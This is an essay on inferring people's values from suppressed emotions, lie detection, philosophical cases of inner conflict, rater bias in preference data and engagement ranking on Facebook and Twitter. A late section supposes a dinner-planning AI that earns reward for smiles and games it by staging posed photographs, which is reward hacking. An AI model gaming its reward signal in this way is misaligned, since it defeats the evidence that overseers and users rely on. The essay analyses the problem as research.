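No single sign revealed everyone's lies. Some people's lies showed in their cheeks and others' in their eyebrows, and a few people switched from one to the other during the experiment. A detector would therefore need examples of each person's lies, and might need new ones later. Such examples are easy to collect when the lie is about which of two words came through an earphone, but much harder when it is about whether someone likes her friends.

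In the second half of the experiment, players also earned points when their partner mistook a true statement for a lie, which gave them a reason to look dishonest while telling the truth. Zhou, Jenkins and Zhu (2023) studied this kind of bluff directly in *An Honest Joker reveals stereotypical beliefs about the face of deception*.

They filmed 40 students in Shanghai playing the last turn of a card game. The student holds two cards, one of which is a joker that nobody wants. An opponent chooses a card and asks whether it is safe, and the student always answers "safe". The researchers compared three situations:

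- The card is safe, and the student wants the opponent to believe it.
- The card is the joker, and the student wants the opponent to take it.
- The card is safe, but the student wants the opponent to think it is the joker and take the other card.

Software measured the students' facial movements. When students lied, their faces changed in ways they were unaware of, which supports the idea of leakage. When they told the truth but wanted to seem dishonest, their movements were stronger and lasted longer, about 2.9 seconds on average compared with 2.2 for lies and 2.0 for plain truths. They also used stereotypical signs of lying, such as looking away, which differed from the signs that appeared when they really lied.

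The students were performing for a camera and stood to earn a cash bonus if they fooled their audience, so their faces may have been livelier than in a real game. Still, the experiment suggests that people who know a machine is monitoring them for signs of hidden emotion can fake those signs. A system trained on onlookers' labels might also learn the stereotype that liars look away, and miss many lies.

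However, the false leaks in this game differed detectably from the real ones. A detector trained on actual lies could in principle screen out the false leaks, at least until people learned which cues it used.

### From lies about facts to lies about values

Stuart Armstrong's 2018 post *Using lying to detect human values* proposes a way to use lie detection for value learning. We sometimes notice that a person doesn't have the values she claims, because she hesitates or grimaces. But according to Armstrong's theorem with Mindermann, nobody can deduce an irrational person's values from her behaviour alone. Armstrong therefore asks why people would give themselves away when they lie about something no one could check.

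Armstrong's explanation is that people have a model of their own values and use the same model to understand others, so their values feel like facts to them, and lying about values produces the same signs as lying about facts. He suggests training an AI to detect lies about facts, where researchers know the truth, and then applying it to a large collection of statements about values. Statements that the AI doesn't flag as lies are evidence of what people value. This method requires the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

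The proposal is attractive because it uses emotional signals to decide which statements to believe, and doesn't treat the signals themselves as values. The detector may flag the dinner guest's lie that the food is lovely, but it shouldn't flag her statement the next day that she cares more about her friend than about the food, because she means it.

However, the evidence on lying makes the premise doubtful. Shuster and colleagues' detector relied on signs that differed between people and sometimes changed within a single session. Armstrong's detector would have to work on strangers and on a different kind of lie. Polygraphs have trouble distinguishing lying from other causes of arousal, and honest statements about values can cause strong arousal. A man who admits he never loved his father may sweat and hesitate far more than one who falsely says he enjoys opera.

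False alarms would be common, as with the brain decoders. If one value statement in ten is a lie and the detector is right 73% of the time about both lies and sincere statements, more than three-quarters of its flags are wrong. We would also learn less from a correct flag than in the laboratory, where there were only two possible words, so anyone who lied about hearing "line" must have heard "tree". Someone who lies about loving opera may hate it, be bored by it or never have seen one.

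Sincere self-deception is a more basic problem. A reader's comment under the post points out that many people who claim values they don't seem to have aren't lying. They believe they are kind or love animals, and don't notice the things they do that suggest otherwise. Such a person has no reason to hesitate or grimace. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag her statement, because it tests only whether she believes what she says.

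Armstrong could reply that a person's model of herself defines her values, as his post suggests. If her model includes kindness to animals, then she values it and just fails to live up to it. That may reasonably describe someone who keeps meaning to give up meat. It is less convincing for someone who would be unmoved if you showed her how badly she treats her dog. To tell the two people apart, a system needs evidence of how they respond when they learn the facts, which a lie detector doesn't provide.

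According to another comment, "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative than "I value animals", which conveys very little. The dinner guest could likewise say sincerely that she values both good food and her friends without indicating which she values more.

### How a long recording outweighs a person's word

Designers can sensibly combine what people say with what their faces show, but the standard way of weighting the two can give a hidden emotion far too much influence.

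In a constructed example, a system estimates how much the guest wants these dinners to continue, with positive numbers meaning that she does. Her considered statement gives an estimate of +2, with an error standard deviation of 1. Video of her face gives −1, with a standard deviation of 3 for each frame. The statement is much better evidence than a single frame.

The standard method weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which is its standard deviation squared:

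estimate = (w₁ × 2 + w₂ × (−1)) / (w₁ + w₂)

The statement's weight w₁ is 1/1², or 1. If the errors in different frames are independent, averaging *n* frames divides the camera's variance by *n*, so its weight w₂ is *n*/9. After 9 frames, both weights are 1 and the estimate is 0.5. After 900 frames, which take half a minute at 30 frames a second, the camera's weight is 100 and the estimate is −0.97. This estimate implies that she wants the dinners to stop, and her statement has little effect on it.

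The mistake is to assume that all the camera's errors are random. If she has a naturally stern face, or if the camera is picking up her distaste for the food rather than her view of the evening, every frame is wrong in the same direction. To allow for this, the designer can add the variance of a systematic error to the camera's variance. If that error has a standard deviation of 2, the total variance after 900 frames is 9/900 + 2², or 4.01. The camera's weight falls to about 0.25 and the estimate rises to 1.40. More video would barely change either number, because it shrinks only the 9/900 term.

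But the statement may also have a systematic error. She might be saying what a good friend ought to say, even to herself. If the designer assigns that error the same standard deviation of 2, the statement's variance becomes 1 + 4 = 5 and its weight falls to 0.2. The estimate is then 0.34.

| What the system assumes | Frames | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only random errors | 9 | 0.50 |
| Only random errors | 900 | −0.97 |
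| The camera may have a systematic error | 900 | 1.40 |
| The camera and the statement may both have one | 900 | 0.34 |

The last three rows use the same data. The two sources differ by 3 points in the recordings, but the camera could be reading 3 points too low, the statement could be 3 points too high, or the error could be any mixture of the two. The same problem arose with the guest's polite smiles, where a system with the wrong display rule grew more confident with every dinner.

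Adding sensors helps only if their errors differ. A second camera would record the same stern face, and a skin sensor might respond to the strain of being polite. The designer could learn more by asking the guest again when the cook isn't there, or by checking how her face looks on evenings she clearly enjoys. If what she says still conflicts with what her face suggests, the system needs a normative assumption about which has more authority.

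## Whether the suppressed reaction or the considered judgement is the person's value

A system that could read hidden feelings perfectly would still need a way to handle conflicts between those feelings and what the person thinks. Philosophers have studied such conflicts for decades, and their best-known cases support opposite conclusions about whether the feeling or the judgement reflects what the person values.

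A drug addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, sympathises with a man escaping slavery but believes he ought to turn him in. A manager is furious with a colleague but keeps her voice calm, because she doesn't want to be someone who shouts at people. Most readers would want a helpful system to side with the addict's judgement, Finn's sympathy and the manager's self-control, but it is hard to find one rule that gives all three answers.

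### The addict who wishes he didn't want the drug

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* describes an addict who wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain. These are first-order desires, which are desires to do something. He also has a second-order desire, which is a desire about his own desires. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks the addict can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him.

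To make a desire their own in this sense, a person must want to act on it, not just to have it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

A system that detected the addict's craving and ordered the drug for him would treat him as a wanton. The craving may be the strongest signal his body produces, and it can stay strong after he has stopped enjoying the drug.

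Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just one more desire, with no obvious claim to authority over the rest. Suppose a teenager loves drawing and wishes he didn't, because his friends mock it. The love of drawing seems more his own than the wish to be rid of it. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires. That describes an addict who has thought hard about his life, but perhaps not the teenager. A system would need to know a good deal about both to tell the difference.

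### Fears that outlast the belief

A man knows that the spider in his bath is harmless but is still too afraid to pick it up. Philosophers call such fear a recalcitrant emotion because it persists against the person's own judgement.

Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) gave an influential account of reactions that conflict with what a person believes. Visitors to a glass walkway high above the floor of the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble. Gendler says they have an "alief" that they are in danger. An alief is a bundle of an impression, a feeling and an urge to act, which a situation sets off automatically, whatever the person believes. Gendler also cites experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew it was fudge.

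If a system took these reactions as preferences, it would steer visitors off a walkway they had paid to stand on. But it shouldn't ignore the fear either. After calm reflection, the man with the spider may still want someone else to remove it because he hates being frightened. That preference takes his fear into account without assuming that spiders are dangerous.

### What a better-informed self would want

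Some philosophers think reflection deserves authority because of the information it takes into account. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires with what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process.

In Peter Railton's version, from *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, and the answer is clear fluids. The informed Lonnie isn't thirsty or confused, so he advises the ill Lonnie rather than choosing for himself.

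These accounts give the right answer in the milk case, but nobody can ask the informed Lonnie what he wants. A system would have to predict his answer, and could easily mistake its own opinion for his. Vivid information can also change people in ways that have little to do with what they value. If the dinner guest dwelt on the details of digestion, she might stop wanting to eat in company, and it would be odd to conclude that she had never valued it.

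In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel considered whether AI should be aligned with a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or moral values. He found problems with relying on any one of these. Behaviour can reveal preferences that harm the person or others, and even an informed preference may be unfair to somebody else. He favoured principles that combine several of these targets and that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

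A suppressed emotion isn't on Gabriel's list, but it could be evidence for several of the items. Lonnie's nausea bears on his interests, and it might prompt the question that leads him to the facts about milk.

### When hiding the feeling is the point

The addict would be glad to lose his craving, and whether he hides it makes little difference. But the manager's effort to keep her voice level is itself good evidence of what she values. A system that discarded this effort as interference and kept her anger would lose the better evidence.

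Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, defends this kind of control. She imagines systems that accurately infer people's feelings in real time, and argues that greater accuracy could make them more harmful. A teacher may hide frustration to avoid discouraging a struggling pupil, and a doctor may hide worry to reassure a patient. Someone may apologise while still irritated because he knows he was wrong and means to get over it. If a device showed his irritation to the person receiving the apology, the apology might fail even though he meant it.

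Prégent calls some of these expressions aspirational. People express forgiveness they are still learning to feel, or promise patience they know will be tested. She thinks we ordinarily judge their sincerity by whether they endorse the stance and live by it over time, and that their feelings at that moment are the wrong test. She would therefore bar institutions from using detected emotions to judge people's sincerity or performance, even if the detection were perfect.

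For value learning, the manager's behaviour over the next few months, such as whether she treats the colleague fairly, is better evidence of her values than her pulse during one meeting.

Prégent concedes that exposing people's feelings can sometimes prevent harm, as when someone fakes kindness to exploit a vulnerable person, and she allows for closer scrutiny in narrow, high-stakes settings. Even if people adapted to having their feelings on view, she argues, whatever practices replaced apology and reassurance could not serve the same purpose, because people would lose the chance to take responsibility for a stance before their feelings matched it.

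That reply seems too strong. Long-married people can often hear irritation in an apology and still accept the apology. The harm in Prégent's examples comes mostly from others treating the detected feeling as the truth about the person, and people can learn not to do that. But employers with a dashboard of their staff's emotions would have little reason to learn it.

Her argument is mainly about revealing feelings to other people, so a system that noticed the manager's anger and told nobody would avoid much of the harm. It could still undermine the manager by acting on the anger, for instance by quietly scheduling fewer meetings with the colleague.

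It also matters what the manager rejects. She may object only to shouting, and still think that the colleague wronged her by taking credit for her work. Or she may think that her anger is unfair and wish it would go away. Her voice is level in both cases, but in the first her anger is a good guide to something she cares about, and a system that ignored it would miss a real grievance.

### Huckleberry Finn

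Twain's novel is set in the American South before the abolition of slavery. Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. Finn has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is theft, and his conscience troubles him more the closer Jim gets to freedom. He sets out in a canoe to report Jim. When two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Finn can't do it and says Jim is white. Afterwards he thinks he was weak and did wrong.

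Jonathan Bennett used this scene in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) to show that sympathy can be a better guide than principle. He compared it with the case of Heinrich Himmler, who helped to organise the murder of millions of Jews. Himmler told SS generals that the killing was hard to bear and praised them for going through with it. In Bennett's account, Himmler felt some sympathy but suppressed it for the sake of his principles. Bennett also notes that Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a division in his mind. If the physician was right, these symptoms reflected something better than anything in Himmler's considered view.

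Bennett thinks people need principles for occasions when their sympathies fail or are partial, and should revise those principles when they keep conflicting with sympathy.

A value-learning system also has to determine whether Finn's sympathy is more truly his than his principles are. The sympathy is morally better, but that doesn't make it more his own. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that Finn can't hand Jim over because, during their weeks on the raft, he has talked with Jim, relied on him and come to see him as a person much like himself. On her account, Finn is responding to a good reason and isn't merely squeamish, although he couldn't state the reason and would deny that it was one. For Arpaly, what someone cares about can show in what he notices and responds to, even if it isn't part of how he understands himself.

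A defender of considered judgement can accept nearly all of this. Finn hasn't properly reflected yet, since he has only repeated what adults told him. If he did reflect on what he has learned about Jim, he would probably side with his sympathy.

The defence works, but it means a system can no longer treat Finn's sincere and carefully stated belief as his considered preference. The system has to predict what he would think if he reflected better, and the sympathy he regards as a weakness is one of its best clues.

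Describing Finn's case as a conflict between feeling and judgement also leaves out his guilt, which is an intense emotion too. Later in the novel he writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, and immediately feels light and clean. A system that learned his values from that relief would have sent the letter. Finn instead remembers Jim's kindness on the river, decides that he would rather go to hell, and tears it up.

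### Fear, hardship and emotions as perceptions

People also hide feelings because showing them is dangerous. A woman whose husband controls her money may say that she is content while her body shows fear whenever he comes home. Her fear and her considered preference probably agree, and only her statement conflicts with them. If she could speak safely, she would say that she wanted to leave. A system would be right to defer to her considered preference, but if it mistook her statement for that preference, it would help to keep her in the marriage.

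Hardship can have a similar effect without anyone forcing it. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well off they are. Emotional signals might reveal that someone who says she needs nothing still feels the lack, but if she has stopped feeling it, the signals will match her claim to be content.

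Christine Tappolet gives a more general reason to trust emotions in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), where she regards them as perceptions of value. Fear presents a dog as dangerous, much as sight presents a wall as white. Perceptions can persist when we know better, just as two equal lines can still look unequal after we have measured them. The theory can therefore explain why a man fears a spider he knows is harmless. On this view, he misperceives the spider, while Finn correctly perceives what he owes to Jim.

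If this is right, an emotion is worth considering even when it contradicts everything the person believes. But the comparison with sight doesn't show which emotions are accurate. We can measure the lines, but we need a moral judgement to decide whether sympathy or guilt fits Finn's situation. Also, a perception of danger gives us information about the dog, and the person's fear shows what she values only because she has something to lose.

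Emotions also depend on a person's existing values, which may be bad. Sripada and Stich (2004), in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, call a person's stored norms, goals and values her "value structure", and point out that most leading theories of emotion say it helps trigger emotions. One such theory holds that people feel anger at a demeaning offence against themselves or those close to them. People have to learn the local norms to know what counts as demeaning. Genes, experience and culture all contribute to a value structure, and Sripada and Stich argue that each can introduce harmful norms, goals or values. The resulting emotions will usually be irrational.

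They measure rationality by reproductive success in a person's actual surroundings, which is hardly what a value-learning system should care about. Their account of where emotions come from is still useful without that measure. Finn's guilt, for example, comes from norms he absorbed, so a feeling isn't more authentically a person's own merely because it arrives without effort. Some fears also bypass the value structure entirely, and a startle at a loud noise reveals almost nothing about a person's goals.

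### Observers find the values they approve of

Experiments on the "true self" suggest that if researchers asked people which side of someone's inner conflict is the real person, the answers would mostly reflect the respondents' own values. Asking people would therefore probably not let researchers avoid the philosophical question.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to imagine someone very unlike themselves who had changed, such as a neglectful father who became a good one, or the reverse. Participants chose whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self, described by the researchers as the deepest and most essential part of him, or from his "surface self", the things he had learned from society or other people. They were more likely to credit the true self when the change was for the better. In a second experiment, liberals were more likely to credit the true self for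 changes that fitted liberal values, and conservatives for changes that fitted conservative ones. In a third, the effect didn't depend on whether the behaviour came from a belief or a feeling.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 participants in the originals. The figures below are partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in answers an effect explains once other effects are set aside.

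| Effect on judgements of the true self | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the change was morally good or bad (forced choice) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Whether the change was morally good or bad (rating scale) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Whether the change fitted the observer's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first effect shrank by about half on one measure and a third on the other, but remained large. The political effect was much larger than in the original. Lee and Feldman changed some of the wording and the rating scale, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the direction is the same throughout. They did not repeat the third experiment, so the evidence about beliefs and feelings is weaker.

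The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) summarises a real case of this kind that Joshua Knobe discussed. Mark Pierpont was a gay man who believed he could and should stop being gay. People who think gay relationships are valuable tend to see his desires as the real Pierpont, while those who disapprove tend to see his resistance that way. The writer Noah Millman replied that the real Pierpont is the one in conflict, since the desire and the repression both come from him.

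This is a serious problem for any system that learns from observers' labels. Suppose labellers watch a man like Pierpont and mark either his desire or his resistance as his value, and 80% choose whichever side they approve of while the rest choose the other. If 70% approve of the desire, then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, will label it as his value. If only 30% approve, 38% will. The majority label changes with the labellers' approval even when the man's behaviour and feelings stay the same.

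Labellers from Finn's home town would have said that his conscience reflected his true self. A system trained on their labels would have reproduced that judgement and appeared highly accurate when tested on more labels from the same town.

Observers' moral judgements affect more than their beliefs about a person's true self. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses earlier findings that these judgements also affect what observers think a person values, whether they call him happy and whether they see him as weak-willed. So asking labellers "what does this person value?" instead of asking about his "true self" wouldn't keep their own moral judgements out of their answers.

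The wording of the question put to labellers may also affect their answers. In *Deciding to be Authentic*, people favoured intuition over deliberation more when authenticity was important to a decision. Labellers asked what someone "authentically" wants may therefore lean towards her gut reaction, while those asked for the wisest choice may lean towards her reflection. Designers could test for bias by writing each case in two versions, with the value that labellers approve of presented as a feeling in one and as a belief in the other. If the labels follow that value in both versions, they reflect the labellers' morality.

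Readers' own values may also shape how they judge the philosophers' examples. They approve of staying off drugs and of helping Jim, and in each case they identify the real person with the side they approve of. A miser might feel sudden urges to give money away, hate them and wish they would stop. His desires would have the same structure as those of Frankfurt's addict, but most people would hesitate to call his generosity alien to him. The experiments don't show that Frankfurt or Arpaly is wrong, but they are a reason to rely less on how obvious the cases feel.

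### Reflection can mislead too

Like feelings, considered judgements have to be inferred from imperfect evidence. In practice, a system can only learn what people endorse through proxies such as survey answers, ratings and choices.

Developers train chatbots partly on the choices of paid raters, who compare two answers and pick the better one. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that these choices may reflect the rater's state as well as the answers. Raters who spend their days reading about abuse or suicide, with low pay and little support, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval.

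In their model, a fraction *f* of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by *δ*. If *p*₀ is the chance without strain, then across all labels it is

p = p₀ + fδ

If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, the overall shift is 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. As with the video of the dinner guest, more data won't remove a systematic error. Shared working conditions also make the error harder to detect. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, the data are only about as precise as data from 48 independent raters. Training can increase the bias, since a chatbot learns to produce more of whatever scores slightly higher.

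All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and they acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is lacking. Most of the documented strain is among content moderators, whose work is similar but not the same. Evidence that raters' preferences stay stable over long sessions and after upsetting material would weaken their hypothesis. For now, it is a plausible explanation of how an apparently deliberate choice could reflect a suppressed emotion.

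Evidence about stated priorities is firmer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how important seven qualities were to them in an AI's answers, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. If people know and apply their own priorities, someone who cares more than others about facts should reward factual answers more.

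For features that software could measure in the text, the weight of a feature in someone's ratings rose by an average of only 0.09 points on a 100-point scale when they gave the matching quality more importance, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, mattered far more. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.56 more points, with other measured features held constant.

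Chen and colleagues found that people's priorities matched their ratings when other participants' impressions, rather than features of the text, were used to measure how factual or creative each model was. This complicates the conclusion that people don't know what they want. The text measures were crude. The one for "factual and informative", for instance, counted numbers and capitalised words. When both kinds of measure were in one analysis, the average link was 0.85 points for other people's impressions and zero for the text features. Some of that difference may come from averaging over many people, because impressions of a whole model are less noisy than features of one answer.

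People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. Knowing their relative general priorities added no detectable information about this. So a concrete request can reveal something that a statement of principle leaves out.

Neither people's stated priorities nor their comments from other conversations helped much in predicting which answer they would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. None of the four ways of adding stated priorities clearly improved on that. Adding the comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from using a better general model. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, so longer histories might help more.

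These findings are evidence against treating a survey slider rating as someone's considered judgement. They are weaker evidence about reflection itself, since nobody asked participants to study the facts, review their ratings and reconsider. Neither a quick rating that rewards length nor a quick statement that facts matter is a considered preference, so the system has two imperfect proxies, and the stated one isn't automatically better.

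### Three rules on three people

A designer still has to choose what the system does when feeling and judgement conflict. The simplest rule is to always follow the person's considered judgement. The system could also weigh the two against each other, or show the person the discrepancy and ask about it.

| Rule | The addict | Finn | The angry manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow reflection | Helps him stay off the drug | Helps him report Jim, if it goes by what he now believes | Leaves the anger out, and perhaps the grievance too |
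| Weigh both | May give in to a strong craving | May protect Jim, if sympathy outweighs belief and guilt | May act on anger she rejects |
| Show the discrepancy and ask | Works if he isn't craving at the time | May only confirm his low opinion of his sympathy | Works if it asks her privately |

Following a person's considered judgement works well when they already know about the feeling and have taken it into account. The addict knows that he craves the drug, so detecting the craving with a sensor gives him no new information for his decision. The rule fails with Finn unless the system follows the judgement he would reach through better reflection, which he hasn't done yet. In that case the system is acting on a prediction and no longer deferring to him.

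Weighing seems more balanced, but no fixed weight gets both the addict and Finn right. Suppose the system gives judgement a weight of *w* and feeling a weight of 1 − *w*. The addict's judgement against the drug has a strength of 5 and his craving has a strength of 8. The system sides with his judgement only if

5w > 8(1 − w)

which means that *w* must be more than 8/13, or about 0.62. Now give Finn's belief that he should report Jim a strength of 5 and his sympathy a strength of 8. The system protects Jim only if *w* is less than 0.62. The measurements are identical and the right answers are opposite.

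A long recording may also outweigh a single statement, as it did for the dinner guest. Even with perfect measurement, the relative weight of the reaction and the judgement has to vary from case to case, and the strength of the feeling can't determine how. It would be better to base the weight on whether the person has already considered the feeling, whether she formed her judgement under pressure, and whether either rests on a false belief. A system can find out some of this by asking her.

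Asking lets the person decide what her reaction means. The manager may say that she's angry about the stolen credit and would like help raising it calmly, which no sensor could have detected. The man with the spider may want help to overcome his fear, or may just want the spider gone.

How the system asks matters a great deal. It should ask the addict on a day when he isn't craving, and about particular choices, since the people in Chen and colleagues' data revealed more through concrete requests than through general priorities. The dinner guest will reveal more if asked "Shall I suggest a different dish next time?" than if asked how much she values honesty. The system should avoid stating a feeling as a fact, because it will often be wrong, and a person who hears that she seems angry may start looking for something to be angry about. Some questions are too dangerous to ask where others might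 see the answer, as with the woman who fears her husband.

Being asked about every frown would be tiresome as well, and Prégent's teacher should be able to hide her frustration without a machine raising it after the lesson. It seems reasonable for the system to ask only about conflicts that keep recurring or that matter to something it is about to do, and otherwise to follow what the person says she wants. A suppressed reaction is then a reason to check with her, but doesn't by itself override what she says.

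This works least well for Finn. He already knows he feels for Jim and is ashamed of it, so hearing about it from a machine would probably make him more ashamed. It might help more to ask him what Jim has done for him on the river and what will happen to Jim if the letter arrives. In the novel, Finn's memories of Jim on the river make him tear the letter up. If he still wanted to post it after thinking these questions over, the system should refuse to help. It wouldn't need to settle which part of Finn was the real one, because Jim doesn't want to go back to slavery, and Jim's wishes count whatever Finn feels or believes.

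## What happens when a system acts to improve the signal

A system that notices a reaction and asks about it does not change the reaction. But if designers reward the system for getting better reactions, it may get them in ways that make them worthless as evidence.

Suppose a system plans the dinner parties and earns reward for smiles. On past evenings, guests smiled about twice for every point of enjoyment they later reported on a ten-point scale, so an evening they rated 4 brought 8 smiles. The system then suggests that the cook take photographs. The guests pose all evening and smile 30 times, but they find it tedious and would rate the evening 3. Under the old ratio, 30 smiles would imply a rating of 15 out of 10. The records were accurate, but they included no evenings with a photographer, and the system earns more reward by choosing evenings like this one, when the ratio no longer holds.

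The photographs produce the sign of a feeling without the feeling, like the smiley faces in Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard. A system can also produce a real feeling without the good that usually comes with it. If the cook keeps refilling the glasses, the guests will feel cheerful, as they would on Yudkowsky's happiness drug, but they won't be better friends. People may also change what they show because they know something depends on it. Once the guest realises a grimace takes a dish off the menu, she may start grimacing on purpose, or keep a pleasant face to protect the cook.

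The taxi in the experiment could do little to please its viewers except drive well. Systems that choose what millions of people see have many more ways to please them.

### Five likes for an angry face

In 2016 Facebook let users react to posts with five new emoji: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 its ranking software counted each of these as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal company documents. Facebook reasoned that a post had made a stronger emotional impression on someone who picked an emoji than on someone who just clicked "like".

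The emoji soon became part of a broader measure called "meaningful social interactions". Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook set the weights in a little over a month, partly by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji 5 and a substantial comment 30. The software could then multiply the total by a number for how close the people were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

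A photograph of a dog that gets 100 likes from friends would score 100 points. An insulting political post that gets 20 angry faces and 10 long comments would score 400. Even if all of these angry faces and comments came from strangers, the post would score 120, still more than the photograph. The real software used thousands of other signals, but this part of the formula counted how strongly people reacted and ignored whether the reaction was pleasant.

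Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the Washington Post's headline because Facebook gave extra weight to all five emoji, not just to anger. The correction is fair, and it also shows that a company can reward anger without meaning to. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, encouraged users to click "angry" when they disliked something, although the software would then show similar posts more often.

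Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. But users clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned only about 3% as many points as likes. Their effect must have been concentrated on particular kinds of post, and arguments in the comments probably mattered more.

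The formula also changed what people posted. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that one Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and it suited them to blame Facebook. There is less doubt that people posted comments such as "yes" or a single full stop to push a post up the feed, because each comment counted as 15 likes.

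Facebook lowered the weight of the angry face in stages:

| When | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 |
| Autumn 2020 | 0 |

After the last change to the angry reaction's weight, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. At about the same time, Facebook also raised the weight of "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the improvement. Still, these results suggest there was little trade-off between reducing harmful content and keeping users active, which the company had debated for years.

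### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Facebook's users might have wanted the angry posts they were shown, since people who care about politics may choose to follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the tweet author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets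 like it.

The differences below are in standard deviations. A positive number means that the tweets Twitter selected scored higher than the most recent ones.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's selection also contained more hostility towards readers' political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. The comparison tweets came from the same period and only from accounts the readers followed, so their choice of whom to follow doesn't explain the difference.

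Twitter's ranking selected much angrier political tweets, but readers wanted them only slightly less than the recent ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a reader comparing one political tweet from each set would prefer the recent one about 55% of the time.

Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's selection to make readers feel happier and less angry, since companies test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers felt slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. A system that counted any strong reaction as a success would have scored well on all four emotions.

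The researchers also reranked each person's tweets, about 20, by what that person said they wanted. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. However, it was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this bias. That may be a better feed, but it depends on a judgement about hostility that the users didn't make.

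Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. A quick "yes" to a tweet isn't a considered preference either, though it is probably closer to one than a pause while scrolling is.

### Why longer sessions can mean less benefit

Twitter's own tests showed that people spend more time on the site with engagement-based ranking. Facebook saw the same pattern. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote an employee who wrote that usage drops immediately wherever the company switches ranking off. These results don't by themselves show that people are better off with ranking.

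Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to show why this doesn't follow, even for a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has nearly emptied it, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

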